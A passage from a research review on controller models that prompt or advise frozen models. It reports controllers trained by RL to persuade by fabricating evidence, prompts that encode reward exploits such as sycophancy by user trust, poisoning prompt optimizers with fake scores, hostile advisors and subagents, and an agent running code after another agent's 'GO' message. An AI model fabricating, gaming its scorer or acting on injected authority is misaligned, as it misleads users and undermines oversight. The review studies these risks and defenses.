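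This is only a correlation. A controller may fabricate when it is already arguing well, and a strategy that works alongside others may not work alone. Wei's catalog also applies the label "aligned" generously, including to anchoring (offering a first figure that pulls later judgments towards it), confirmation bias and time pressure. El-Sayed's team list anchoring among the mechanisms of harmful persuasion, and by their definition, some of the strategies left after removing all 11 misaligned ones would still be manipulation.

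Training can reinforce a lie even when an honest argument could have worked just as well. Suppose a controller writes four arguments for a stubborn judge. The three honest ones shift the judge's belief by 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and the fourth, which invents a witness, shifts it by 0.8. Under GRPO, the fabricated argument gets an advantage of 1.71, and even the best honest one gets −0.30. A better honest argument might also have reached 0.8, but GRPO compares only the arguments the controller wrote.

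### Lies or mistakes?

Wei and colleagues call a fabricated claim deception if the controller recognizes that the evidence doesn't support it, and hallucination if the controller doesn't recognize this. To find out which was happening, they collected fabricated claims from each controller at three points in training (steps 0, 50 and 100), 100 claims from each point. They then asked the controller, as it was at each of these points, whether each claim about the case was true.

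The controller was questioned in two ways. In one, it saw the case and the evidence but not the argument. In the other, it was returned to the point in the trial just before it made the claim, and the judge interrupted with a question it had to answer truthfully.

Claims from late in training were easier to recognize as false than early ones, so the fabrications had become more blatant. But controllers from late in training were worse than earlier ones at recognizing any given set of fabrications. All controllers made more mistakes mid-trial than when asked directly.

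Wei's team conclude that some fabrications come from hallucination rather than deliberate deception. The answers to the direct question support this, because the controller had no obvious reason to lie there. The answers given mid-trial are harder to interpret. A prosecutor who has just told the judge something false might well repeat it when the judge asks, so a wrong answer could be another lie. The claims themselves are also somewhat noisy. The paper illustrates the test with a claim that nobody reported seeing a phantom on a certain night, in a trial over a killing during a ghost scare, but the auditor's instructions say that statements about missing evidence don't count as fabrications.

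The team added a second training goal, which was to teach the controllers to recognize fabrications. The training used real evidence, invented claims, real evidence with one detail changed, and real evidence in different words. The controllers became almost perfect at telling true from false but used about as many misaligned strategies as before, which suggests that ignorance was not the main cause. By the team's definitions, this training may have turned some hallucinations into lies, since the controllers could now tell that the claims were false.

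The distinction makes little difference to people who rely on the judge, because an innocent defendant goes to prison either way. But it matters for prevention, since a controller that lies already has the information it needs to be honest and lacks only an incentive to use it.

### Instructions, clean examples and penalties

The simplest remedy is to tell the controller what it may not do. Wei's team gave it definitions of all 42 strategies and forbade the 11 misaligned ones. Before reinforcement learning, these instructions reduced the number of misaligned strategies per case by 6.2% for the smaller controller and 13.8% for the larger.

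They also tried to teach the controller to argue honestly by training it to imitate 614 arguments in which the auditor found nothing misaligned. Some controllers learned from their own clean arguments, and others from those of GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger model. Together with the instructions, training on the controllers' own arguments reduced misaligned strategies by 19.2% and 27.2%, and training on GPT-5.4-mini's reduced them by 45.1% and 16.4%.

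Most of this progress disappeared once the controllers trained on belief shift. They quickly went back to misaligned strategies, though the controllers that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini stayed somewhat better than the others. In some cases a controller noted in its private reasoning that a strategy was forbidden, then used it anyway. This is what one would expect if training rewards strategies that the instructions forbid.

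Changing the reward worked better. The team subtracted 0.3 for every misaligned strategy that the auditor found:

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f - 0.3 \sum_k x_k,$$

where $x_k$ is 1 if strategy $k$ appears and 0 if it doesn't. They then trained for 200 steps, with the forbidden strategies still listed in the instructions.

| Starting point | Controller | Change in misaligned strategies per case | Change in belief shift |
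|---|---|---|---|
| No clean examples | 4 billion weights | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| No clean examples | 8 billion weights | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Examples from GPT-5.4-mini | 4 billion weights | −72.1% | +31.0% |
| Examples from GPT-5.4-mini | 8 billion weights | −60.5% | +48.5% |

Without the penalty, and with simpler instructions, training had raised the belief shift by 76% for the smaller controller and 132% for the larger. Honesty therefore made the controllers substantially less persuasive, which is unsurprising because some defendants presumably had good evidence on their side. Combining instructions, examples from GPT-5.4-mini and the penalty worked best, giving these small controllers a balance of persuasiveness and honesty similar to that of GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5.

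The penalty reduced coercive strategies much more than distortions such as fabrication. One reason may be that the formula counts each strategy only once per case, so inventing a second witness adds no further penalty. A single fabrication also still raises the reward whenever it adds more than 0.3 to the belief shift. In the example with four arguments, the penalty lowers the fabricated argument's reward from 0.8 to 0.5, but its advantage barely changes, from 1.71 to 1.63. If the argument also used a second misaligned strategy, its reward would fall to 0.2, and the best honest argument would have a higher reward. Penalizing every fabricated claim, or giving zero reward to any case that contains one, would remove more of the incentive to fabricate.

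The controller could also learn to hide misconduct from the auditor instead of avoiding it. The penalty made the auditor part of the scorer, and the same auditor then measured the improvement, so the table may overstate the reductions. Wei's team repeated the comparison with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the judge and got similar results. That makes it less likely that the findings depend on one receiver, but it doesn't test the auditor.

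### Persuading a different model

If a controller has only learned the quirks of one receiver, its influence should disappear with a different one. Cheng and You tested this by training a controller, Llama-3.2-3B (3 billion weights), to argue for claims from online debates and similar collections. The receiver rated its opinion from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support), and the reward was the change in rating toward the side the controller argued for. They trained the controller with only one receiver, a frozen Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the average change after three rounds of argument, in points on this scale. PPO is an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO.

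| Receiver | Untrained controller | Trained with PPO | Trained with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The training carried over to both new receivers. The improvement was larger with Mistral than with the receiver used in training, and small with Qwen. Cheng and You take this as a sign that the controller didn't just learn to exploit one model. That is likely, but it doesn't mean the controller learned to give better reasons. Similar models can share a weakness, just as some exploits work on several judges. Even the untrained controller moved Mistral's opinion by more than a point, so Mistral seems easy to push in any direction.

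Cheng and You present their work as a study of truthful persuasion, in line with the theory. The theory guarantees truthfulness by assuming that the sender commits to a way of revealing information and that the receiver knows what it is. Cheng and You's trained controller is not bound by such a commitment, and its reward depends only on the receiver's opinion.

Even after training, the controller was a weak persuader. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training, moved Llama-3.1-8B by 1.27 points, more than three times as far as the controller did. Training a small model is therefore not the only way to get a persuasive controller, and not necessarily the most worrying way.

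### Rewarding accurate beliefs

Wei's penalty targets particular strategies. Another approach is to reward the controller for leaving the receiver with accurate beliefs, however it argues. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, did this with a measure they call belief misalignment. It compares how far the listener's beliefs are from the truth before and after a conversation:

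$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert_1 - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert_1\Big).$$

Here $\phi$ lists the true facts as zeros and ones, $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's probabilities for those facts at the start and end, and $n$ is the number of messages the speaker sent. The double bars denote the sum of the differences over all the facts.

Suppose a seller is describing a house without a garage, and the buyer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. If the seller's only message raises this estimate to 90%, the buyer's error grows from 0.5 to 0.9, so the score is 0.4. If the seller instead admits that there is no garage and the buyer's estimate falls to 10%, the score is −0.4.

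This measure handles selected evidence better than a count of false statements does, because a true but one-sided message raises the score if it leaves the listener further from the truth. It would not flag the imaginary teacher if the list of facts contained only the correct answer to the problem. It also does not detect a meaningless string that changes what a model does without changing its stated beliefs. It works only where somebody has a complete list of the relevant facts.

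Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for four other measures. According to Abdulhai's team, ordinary models deceived in about 26% of their messages even when not told to.

The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B as the seller, penalizing it for belief misalignment. The table shows the main results, with misalignment rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

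| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Reinforcement learning against misalignment (PPO) | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |

The headline result is a 77.6% reduction in deception, from 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned model to 0.11 for the trained seller. However, training started from the base model, which scored 0.42. The percentage also depends on the rescaling, since the original measure can be negative.

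Abdulhai and colleagues write that this didn't significantly reduce task performance, but the task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. Something about the training itself, rather than the emphasis on honesty, may have lowered the reward, because the seller trained only to maximize task reward, with a different algorithm, also ended at 0.40. The scores also varied widely between conversations.

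Imitating filtered conversations, without reinforcement learning, cut misalignment to 0.25 and left the task reward almost unchanged. In Wei's experiments, most of the benefit of clean examples disappeared once the controller trained on belief shift. A developer who stops after training on such examples may preserve more honesty than one who goes on to reward influence.

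## Whether people can read what the controller has learned

The penalty in Wei's experiments was possible because an auditor could read what the prosecutor told the judge. A controller influences a frozen model only through text, so people could in principle read what any controller writes, delete the harmful parts and keep the useful ones. They can't do this with a strategy stored in a model's weights, because nobody can read it off billions of numbers. *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, by Biddulph and Carroll, proposes improving a model's instructions instead of its weights so that people can monitor and edit what it learns.

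The argument relies on two assumptions, that the text contains everything the system has learned and that people can tell from reading it what the frozen model will do. Both are most plausible for a static prompt, because there is only one text to read.

### How GEPA revises a prompt

GEPA, the static method in several of the comparisons above, stores everything it learns in a prompt. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe this loop:

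1. The software picks a prompt from a pool that at first contains only the original one.
2. The frozen model attempts a few training examples with this prompt.
3. A scorer grades the attempts and, where possible, adds an explanation, such as a compiler's error message.
4. Another language model reads the prompt, the attempts, the scores and the explanations. It works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
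5. The frozen model repeats the same examples with the new prompt. If the average score improves, the new prompt joins the pool and the software scores it on a separate validation set.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest validation average.

GEPA sometimes revises a prompt other than the current best. Suppose prompt A succeeds on validation questions 1, 2 and 3, prompt B only on question 4, and prompt C on questions 1 and 2. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every question. It then picks between A and B in proportion to the number of questions on which each is best, so it picks A three times as often. B stays in the pool despite its low average because it may contain a lesson that A lacks.

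GRPO learns from a single number per attempt, while GEPA can use the explanation as well. Across six tasks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average and needed up to 35 times fewer attempts. Wahi cites later studies in which simpler prompt searches or training the model's weights did better on some tasks, so GEPA isn't always the better method.

The prompts are long but easy to follow. One started as a single line asking for a search query and grew into a page of advice. One piece of that advice is that if the first document gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the model should search for the region.

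A reader can also see when a prompt is tailored to the test rather than to the job. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for an agent that works in a computer terminal grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195. Some of the new sections were named after individual benchmark tasks, and one gave the exact file path and status code that the checking program required. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) hid the label for what was unsafe from both the agents and GEPA's feedback, but the saved prompts show that GEPA had found other clues that predicted the label.

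Other cases require more judgment, because even with the whole text available, it isn't always clear which instructions are legitimate. *PrefPO* (2026) used a judging model to flag prompts that seemed to game the scoring criteria of instruction-following tasks. The judge flagged 86% of the prompts from an optimizer called TextGrad, 37% of those from PrefPO, and 12.8% of the original prompts, so optimization clearly made gaming more common. But one of the flagged originals asked for startup ideas for developing regions and required the answer to be in English, and the judge flagged it because no criterion mentioned language.

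### Finding and deleting an exploit

Biddulph and Carroll tested whether optimized prompts reveal exploits of the scorer. They built three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards:

- **Hinted MMLU:** Half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The reward favored following the hint where there was one and answering correctly otherwise.
- **Targeted Sycophancy:** Simulated users described mistaken or speculative ideas, and notes from past conversations revealed whether they followed AI advice uncritically. The reward favored agreeing with trusting users and correcting skeptical ones.
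- **Word Chain:** The model linked words through familiar phrases, as in rock, roll, dice, and then criticized its own links. The judging model also read the criticism, so admitting a weak link could lower the score.

They optimized prompts with GEPA, trained other models by reinforcement learning, and compared the two at similar rates of exploitation. They checked whether GEPA's prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models' written reasoning mentioned it. A "significant majority" of the prompts that caused frequent exploitation described the exploit, while the trained models mentioned it less consistently in all three tasks.

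The difference was clearest in Targeted Sycophancy. One optimized prompt contained the complete procedure, which was to look through the notes, debunk the idea if the user consults doctors or lawyers, and confirm it if the user acts on advice without review. The trained models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they didn't believe the user's idea, but they very rarely wrote that their answer depended on how trusting the user was.

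These tasks suit the method because Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without writing any reasoning. Agreeing with a user takes no planning, but cheating on a programming task usually does, and they note that the written reasoning then tends to reveal the cheating. The advantage of prompts would probably be smaller on such programming tasks.

Biddulph and Carroll then used a language model to sanitize the prompts, which means deleting the instructions that describe an exploit and leaving the others. A person could also do this, since each run produces only one prompt. In the sycophancy example, the sanitized prompt still recommended explaining the lack of evidence and suggesting therapy, but no longer sorted users by trust. After sanitization, the score from the flawed reward generally fell, performance by the intended standard rose, and exploitation became less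 common.

This is a good result, and retraining a model offers nothing as simple. But Biddulph and Carroll knew what the exploits were because they had built them. A developer who doesn't know a loophole exists has to recognize it from the prompt alone.

### What a clean prompt can hide

A prompt describes only changes to what the frozen model already does. In an early version of Word Chain, the model often left out the self-criticism even before optimization, so the optimized prompt didn't have to mention this exploit. A developer who relied on the prompt alone could have concluded that the reward was sound. Biddulph and Carroll noticed the problem and changed the task to require as many objections as possible to each link.

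A prompt may also lack something that reinforcement learning would have found. In two of the three tasks, no optimized prompt earned as much reward as the trained models did, so the prompts were missing something those models had learned, which could have been a harmless skill or another exploit. Showing GEPA examples of a trained model's work narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even when the examples left out the model's reasoning. A prompt that contains no exploits is therefore only weak evidence that a reward has no loopholes. The gap also gives developers a commercial reason to prefer reinforcement learning, even though they can't read what it has learned.

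Some instructions have effects that their wording doesn't suggest. In a few cases, the sanitizing model deleted the main description of an exploit but left remnants that still caused it. One remnant described the frozen model as a logic engine built to work with a grading script, which made the model copy the answer more often when the hint was a fake script containing one. Another recommended jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance", which tended to make the model confirm users' delusions with pseudoscience. The remnants still led to less exploitation than the full prompt did. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful person would notice such oddities, which is plausible for these two examples.

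Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for much harder cases. A language model wrote prompts about tone, ritual or persona, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the task, such as "calculate" for mathematics. The researchers tested 24 prompts, had that model write variations on the best five, and repeated this for three rounds. One goal was to make a frozen model always choose option A on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA, Qwen3.5-27B chose A 92.2% of the time when given a direct command and 99.7% of the time when given the apparently unrelated prompts. For the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B on an easier test, the figures were 35.2% and 81.5%.

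The prompts had some connection to the goal. Those for option A drew on the theme of being first, which might have made an alert reader suspicious. The method also failed at more complicated goals. On arithmetic problems, Qwen3.5-27B answered with a prime number 65.7% of the time when given a direct command, but only 15.4% of the time when given the indirect prompts. Still, no sentence in the successful prompts states the exploit, so there is no obvious text for sanitization to delete.

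Batorski's team also found that such prompts can raise accuracy, but this finding is less convincing. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, Qwen3.5-27B solved only 33% of their MATH-500 problems, while the 7-billion-weight reasoner in Xia's experiments solved 92.6% of that test. Qwen3.5-27B may have lost many correct answers to formatting or length limits, and a prompt about style could have recovered some of them.

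Wahi writes that "readability does not make behavior transparent," so reviewers need to test prompts as well as read them. They should run the frozen model with its original prompt and with the sanitized one, and compare how often it exploits the scorer. If the sanitized prompt still leads to more exploitation, something the sanitizing missed is probably responsible. Reviewers should also compare each prompt with its predecessor. In one case Wahi describes, corrupted labels led an optimizer to remove correct compliance rules, which someone reading only the new version could easily have missed.

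### A readable message is not a readable policy

A controller that writes a new message for every input stores what it has learned in its weights. People can read each message $m$, but the rule that selects it, $\pi_\theta(m \mid x)$, is no more readable than any other neural network. The same applies to a trained controller that writes static prompts. *PRL* (2025) trains a language model with GRPO to write prompts, samples some at intervals during training and keeps the one that does best on a validation set. A person who approves that prompt would still need to check the next one the controller writes.

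Suppose a controller advises a frozen model to check its sources for 80% of skeptical users and 20% of trusting ones. Each message is sensible on its own, and so is each decision to send nothing. If the two groups are equally large, the overall rate is 50%, which looks unremarkable. People can detect the discrimination only by comparing the groups, which requires a log that includes the inputs and the cases where the controller sent nothing.

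When the inputs are few, reading the messages can reveal nearly the whole rule. For the advisor that learned how long a review each person wanted, an auditor could enter all 100 names and write down the recommended lengths. Open-ended inputs require sampling. If a share $p$ of messages is harmful and an auditor reads $n$ random ones, the chance of seeing no harmful message is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 300$, this is about 5%. An auditor who finds no harmful messages in a sample of 300 can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are harmful. But a service that sends a million messages a day could still send thousands of harmful ones. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean messages.

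This calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every harmful message, which often requires information that isn't in the message. The auditor in Wei's experiments could identify invented evidence because it had the case file. The calculation also assumes that the sample resembles the inputs the controller will receive in use. If a controller misbehaves on only one input in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing such an input. Biddulph and Carroll raise the same problem for monitoring a model's reasoning, because people see the reasoning only for tasks that have already come up and so can't read all the strategies in advance.

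Paired inputs are more efficient than random ones when an auditor suspects a particular rule. In Targeted Sycophancy, the auditor could keep the user's question fixed and change only the notes about past behavior. If the advice changes consistently, the controller is using those notes. This method can uncover a rare trigger if the auditor thinks to test for it, but it can't show that there are no others.

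A developer could also try to turn the controller's rule into readable text by searching for a single static prompt that makes an untrained model give the same advice, much as Biddulph and Carroll used examples from trained models to guide GEPA. If the prompt worked on most inputs, people could read it as an approximate summary of the rule. The inputs where its advice differed from the controller's would be the best ones to inspect by hand. The summary might still not cover rare inputs, since those contribute little to the average agreement.

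Ordinary text can also affect a model in ways the text's visible meaning doesn't reveal, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) tries to describe these effects in words.

### Prompts that nobody can read

The hopeful argument is weakest when the text makes no sense. In *RLPrompt*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a small trainable network to a frozen language model, DistilGPT-2, and trained the network to choose a prompt one token at a time. The reward depended on how well another frozen model did its task with the finished prompt. After training, they discarded the network and kept the prompt, which was two or five tokens long.

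With 16 training examples per category, the controller's five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy on seven text classification tests, compared with 68.6% for prompts written by people. But many of the controller's prompts were gibberish. One for changing the sentiment of a review was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

Nothing in the reward favored grammar, and very few of the possible five-token strings are normal English, so the best string was unlikely to be grammatical. When Deng's team restricted the network to more fluent tokens, the prompts became far more natural. Their perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, fell from about 254,000 to 82. But the rewritten reviews' score for keeping the original content also fell, from 72.1 to 52.4.

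These strings can also work on other models. A two-token prompt learned on RoBERTa-base classified film reviews with 88.2% accuracy on that model and 89.9% on the larger RoBERTa-large. Transfer from larger to smaller models was worse. The accuracy of prompts learned on RoBERTa-large fell from 90.7% on that model to 76.8% on the smallest version. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) similarly found that many ordinary prompts have unintelligible counterparts with much the same effect, and that these also transfer between models.

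Later research partly explains how such prompts work. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, studied machine-generated prompts for six models. The last token was often intelligible and strongly affected the output. The others were either keywords loosely related to the output or filler that the team could replace with unrelated tokens. Experts could reliably identify the most influential tokens afterwards, so people can partly interpret even prompts that look like gibberish.

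In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took normal sentences and searched for scrambled versions that two small models could translate back. They then asked five other models questions about the scrambled text.

| Version of the text | Correct answers about invented facts (%) | Correct answers to simple arithmetic problems (%) |
|---|---|---|
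| Original | 98 | 88 |
| Words shuffled, symbols added at random | 54 | 27 |
| Optimized scramble | 80 | 54 |

To find out how the models did this, Duan's team removed one token at a time and measured how much the model's internal state changed. Removing tokens from the original sentence changed it most. As a model processed the question that followed, its internal representation of the scrambled text moved closer to its representation of the original, which suggests that it uses the question to infer how the keywords fit together.

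This explains strings that encode a known sentence, but it doesn't fully explain RLPrompt's strings, which didn't start from one. When Duan's team excluded the original words from the scrambled versions, the results became much worse.

Developers can avoid most gibberish by changing what the search rewards. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that it appears because the usual search is ill-posed: making a desired output likely isn't enough to single out a sensible prompt. They treat the task as inferring which prompt probably led to the output. By Bayes' rule,

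$$P(m \mid y) \propto P(y \mid m)\,P(m),$$

where $P(m)$ is the probability of prompt $m$ before considering the output $y$. If this reflects how likely the prompt is as ordinary text, gibberish is at a great disadvantage. A nonsense string that makes the output 90% likely but has a prior probability of $10^{-30}$ loses easily to a sentence that makes it 60% likely and has a prior of $10^{-12}$. Penalizing a controller for drifting from its original version has a similar effect, since an ordinary language model almost never writes nonsense. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely unintelligible prompt from GEPA, where a language model does the rewriting.

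Prompts can be both natural and effective. *ADAPT* (2026) searches for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside a model, and penalizes unnatural text partly to keep the search from getting stuck among poor gibberish prompts. Even without such a penalty, the prompts that activated a feature most strongly tended to be easier for people to interpret, with a correlation of 0.645.

But fluent text can still be unsafe, and attackers often use it to get past filters that look for strange text. Batorski's team compared their readable prompts with gibberish on GPQA, using Qwen3.5-27B. Both led to about the same accuracy (54.4% and 55.2%), but the readable prompts made the model choose option A 99.7% of the time, and gibberish did so 56.7% of the time. A filter against gibberish would therefore have let through the prompts that were better at forcing that answer.

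## Security risks of a model that follows another model's messages

Adding a controller gives outsiders another way to try to influence the frozen model, because the model acts on the controller's messages. They can corrupt the feedback the controller learns from, compromise the controller, or plant text where the frozen model expects the controller's messages.

### Poisoned feedback

A company may tune its prompts on customer requests that its staff can't read for privacy reasons, or buy the scores for its model's answers from an outside service. *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?* (Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested what an attacker could do in either case. GPT-4.1 answered requests, and a second copy read the requests, answers and scores in batches of ten and rewrote the system prompt after each batch, 50 times in all.

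The requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The attack success rate was the share of 300 other harmful requests that the model fulfilled. It started at 7–8%, and the table shows its largest increase during optimization. This is a worst case, because a company might stop at any step, including the one with the highest rate.

| What the attacker controls | Scorer | Change in attack success rate |
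|---|---|---|
| Requests | helpfulness | −0.02 |
| Requests | correctness | +0.18 |
| Scores | harmfulness, in place of helpfulness | +0.48 |
| Requests containing fake scores | helpfulness | +0.23 |
| Requests containing fake scores | correctness | +0.48 |
| Requests containing fake scores, with boundaries marked | helpfulness | +0.07 |

Harmful requests alone made the model slightly safer, because the optimizer responded to the first batch by instructing the model to refuse them. But this effect depended on a helpfulness scorer that apparently also favored harmless answers. The same requests raised the rate by 0.18 with the correctness scorer and by 0.16 with another scorer.

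Replacing the scores did the most damage. The optimizer still had instructions to maximize helpfulness, but the scores it received measured harm, so anyone watching them would have seen them go up. A second optimizer, which revises prompts differently, gave almost the same result (+0.45).

The fake-score attack doesn't require access to the scorer. The attacker adds fake scores to the text of requests, with high values for those likely to get a harmful answer. The optimizer reads requests and scores together and mistakes the fake scores for real ones. When only 10% of the requests were harmful, the rate still rose by 0.10. Zhao and colleagues compare this with the −0.02 in the table, but that run used only harmful requests, so it isn't a proper control.

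Marking where each request begins and ends reduced the effect from 0.23 to 0.07 without lowering the helpfulness score. Even so, the attack success rate rose from 7% to 15%.

GRPO is less exposed to fake scores because its scores reach the update as numbers, although a judging model that reads the request could still be fooled. False scores from the real scorer would work as well as before. If all four messages in a group fail and an attacker changes one 0 to a 1, training reinforces that message as strongly as a real success. The damage would also be harder to find than in Zhao's experiments. The worst prompts there openly told the model to disregard safety, so a reviewer would have rejected them, but a trained controller would store the same lesson in its weights.

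### A compromised controller

*TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, models a compromised agent as one whose system prompt an attacker has altered, while the other agents are unchanged. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) describes an attack that requires no access to any agent's settings. An orchestrator, a model that divides work among other agents, retrieves public data containing malicious text. It then acts on that text and passes private data to an agent that can send messages outside the system.

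*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) measured how much damage a hostile advisor can do. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, had to find a safe download among websites with viruses, choose the best of several online listings that included a scam, or choose the code change that fixed a security flaw. The advisor, GPT-5, knew the right answer and had instructions either to help or to mislead. The models received its messages as suggestions from an external advisor.

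On average, the models solved about 71% of the tasks alone, 91% with the helpful advisor and 31% with the hostile one. Models that did well alone were not reliably better at resisting bad advice. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 percentage points in web navigation but only 10 in the code task. The figures for individual models are rough because the test had only 24 tasks, four of them in web navigation. GPT-5 had no special training for the role, and a controller trained to mislead might do more damage.

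Subagents can also mislead the orchestrator that consults them. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested orchestrators that consulted up to four subagents, one of which had a private harmful goal. When another subagent contradicted the harmful one, the orchestrator still acted on the harmful response 72.0% of the time, averaged over 16 systems. Such contradictions were uncommon, and the harmful subagent kept its influence after one in 760 of 27,826 runs.

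Asking more subagents had limited benefit. When all four subagents replied and one recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

The orchestrators also relied on labels showing which subagents belonged to their own model family. They obtained the harmful response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were accurate and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. In the paper's examples, however, the set of models changes along with the labels, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

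### What authority should advice have?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from the internet communicated through an improvised message board during a security evaluation. According to Robinson and colleagues, one agent reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent concluded that it was authorized and ran the code, although the other agent couldn't authorize it to do so.

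A developer can avoid some of this confusion by choosing where a controller's messages go. In OpenAI's *Model Spec*, instructions in a system or developer message outrank the user's. That priority suits a fixed prompt that somebody has read and approved. But a controller that writes a new system or developer message for every input could overrule the user with text that nobody has checked, and so could anyone who compromised the controller.

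Advice in a user message has the same rank as the user's request. The *Model Spec* resolves conflicts at the same rank in favor of the later message, so advice that arrives after the request could override it. The frozen model might also mistake the controller's claims for the user's, such as a claim that the user has already approved a payment.

A tool result is the best of the three positions for the advice, because it has no authority by default and the developer can specify what the advice is for. For instance, the developer might let the advice influence how the model does a task, but not who receives the results.

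In Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, a cheaper model consults a more capable one and receives the advice as a tool result. Under a suggested system prompt, the cheaper model should give the advice "serious weight", but adapt if a step fails or a source contradicts a specific claim. If its own evidence conflicts with the advice, it should ask the advisor again.

An attacker could still get around the ranking through the advisor, which reads the whole conversation, including the results of earlier tools. The cheaper model might ignore a malicious instruction on a web page, but if the advisor repeats it, the instruction returns as advice and carries serious weight. The advisor receives the conversation as quoted context, which should help. But quoted text can still steer the advisor, at least when it comes from the user, since Anthropic recommends controlling the length of the advice with a line in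 the user's message that addresses the advisor directly. Some advisor models also return encrypted advice, which the developer can't inspect.

A low rank also doesn't stop bad advice that doesn't conflict with any instruction. For example, a recommendation to buy a particular listing doesn't contradict anything the user said, even if the listing is a scam. The hostile advice in Robinson's experiments was only a suggestion, but it still lowered the models' scores by 41 points.

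### Can a model accept only good advice?

A model that can tell good messages from bad ones need not be equally open to both. Robinson's team asked the models to rate each advised action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal). The average rating was 0.54 with the helpful advisor and −0.47 with the hostile one. The models could often recognize bad advice when asked to rate it, but they still followed much of it when they weren't asked for a rating.

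The team's remedy, a vigilance harness, makes this rating part of every decision. One query extracts the action that the advice recommends, another rates that action without seeing the advisor's arguments, and a third chooses an action without any advice. The rating $v$ then updates the trust in the advisor, $\lambda$:

$$P = \frac{(1+v)\lambda}{(1+v)\lambda + (1-v)(1-\lambda)}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \alpha\,|v|\,(P - \lambda).$$

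If the advised action differs from the model's own choice, the harness takes the advice only when $\lambda_{\text{new}}$ exceeds $\tau$, an estimate of how often the model succeeds alone.

This rule is very cautious. With a starting trust of 0.5 and the team's setting of $\alpha = 0.5$, a favorable rating $v$ gives $\lambda_{\text{new}} = 0.5 + 0.25v^2$. A rating of 0.8 raises trust to 0.66, which isn't enough to overrule a model that succeeds 70% of the time. In a task with a single decision, such a model would have to rate the advice above 0.89 before the advice could overrule it. If the model succeeds more than 75% of the time, no first piece of advice can change its choice.

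The table gives the average share of tasks solved, calculated from the changes Robinson's team report. The simpler remedy is to warn the model in the system prompt that the advice may be manipulative.

| Advisor | No defense (%) | Warning (%) | Vigilance harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 91.1 | 75.5 | 73.9 |
| Hostile | 30.6 | 48.7 | 67.0 |

By these figures, the harness keeps less than 3 of the 20 points gained from good advice, although the paper's abstract describes it as retaining the benefit. The models solved 71.2% alone, so using the harness is not very different from having no advisor.

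Without a defense, following the advisor works better than ignoring it as long as the advisor is hostile in fewer than about a third of tasks. However, a virus counts as no worse than a missed bargain in this calculation, and an attacker would choose the tasks where failure does the most harm. Checking advice against independent evidence would be better than being suspicious of all advice. For example, the models in the code task couldn't run code, and tests might have exposed some bad changes without making the models doubt good ones.

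### Training a separate control channel

Another approach is to make a model responsive to one input and resistant to the others. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Steerable by Design* with two new models, Mancelle-3B and Mancelle-400M.

An ordinary language model has to infer from its context what kind of text it is writing. If $c$ is the context and $f$ the kind of text, the probability of the next token $x$ is

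$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_f p(x \mid c, f)\, p(f \mid c).$$

Whoever writes the context $c$ can change $p(f \mid c)$, the probability the model assigns to a feature $f$ of the text, such as whether it is formal or casual. Suppose a slang word has a probability of 0.1% in formal text and 5% in casual text. If the context raises the probability that the text is casual from 10% to 90%, the word's probability rises from 0.59% to 4.51%. If a separate input fixes $f$ as formal, the word's probability stays at 0.1%, although in practice the context can still affect it somewhat through $p(x \mid c, f)$, the probability of the word $x$ given both the context and the feature.

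The Mancelle models learn to use such an input during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text:

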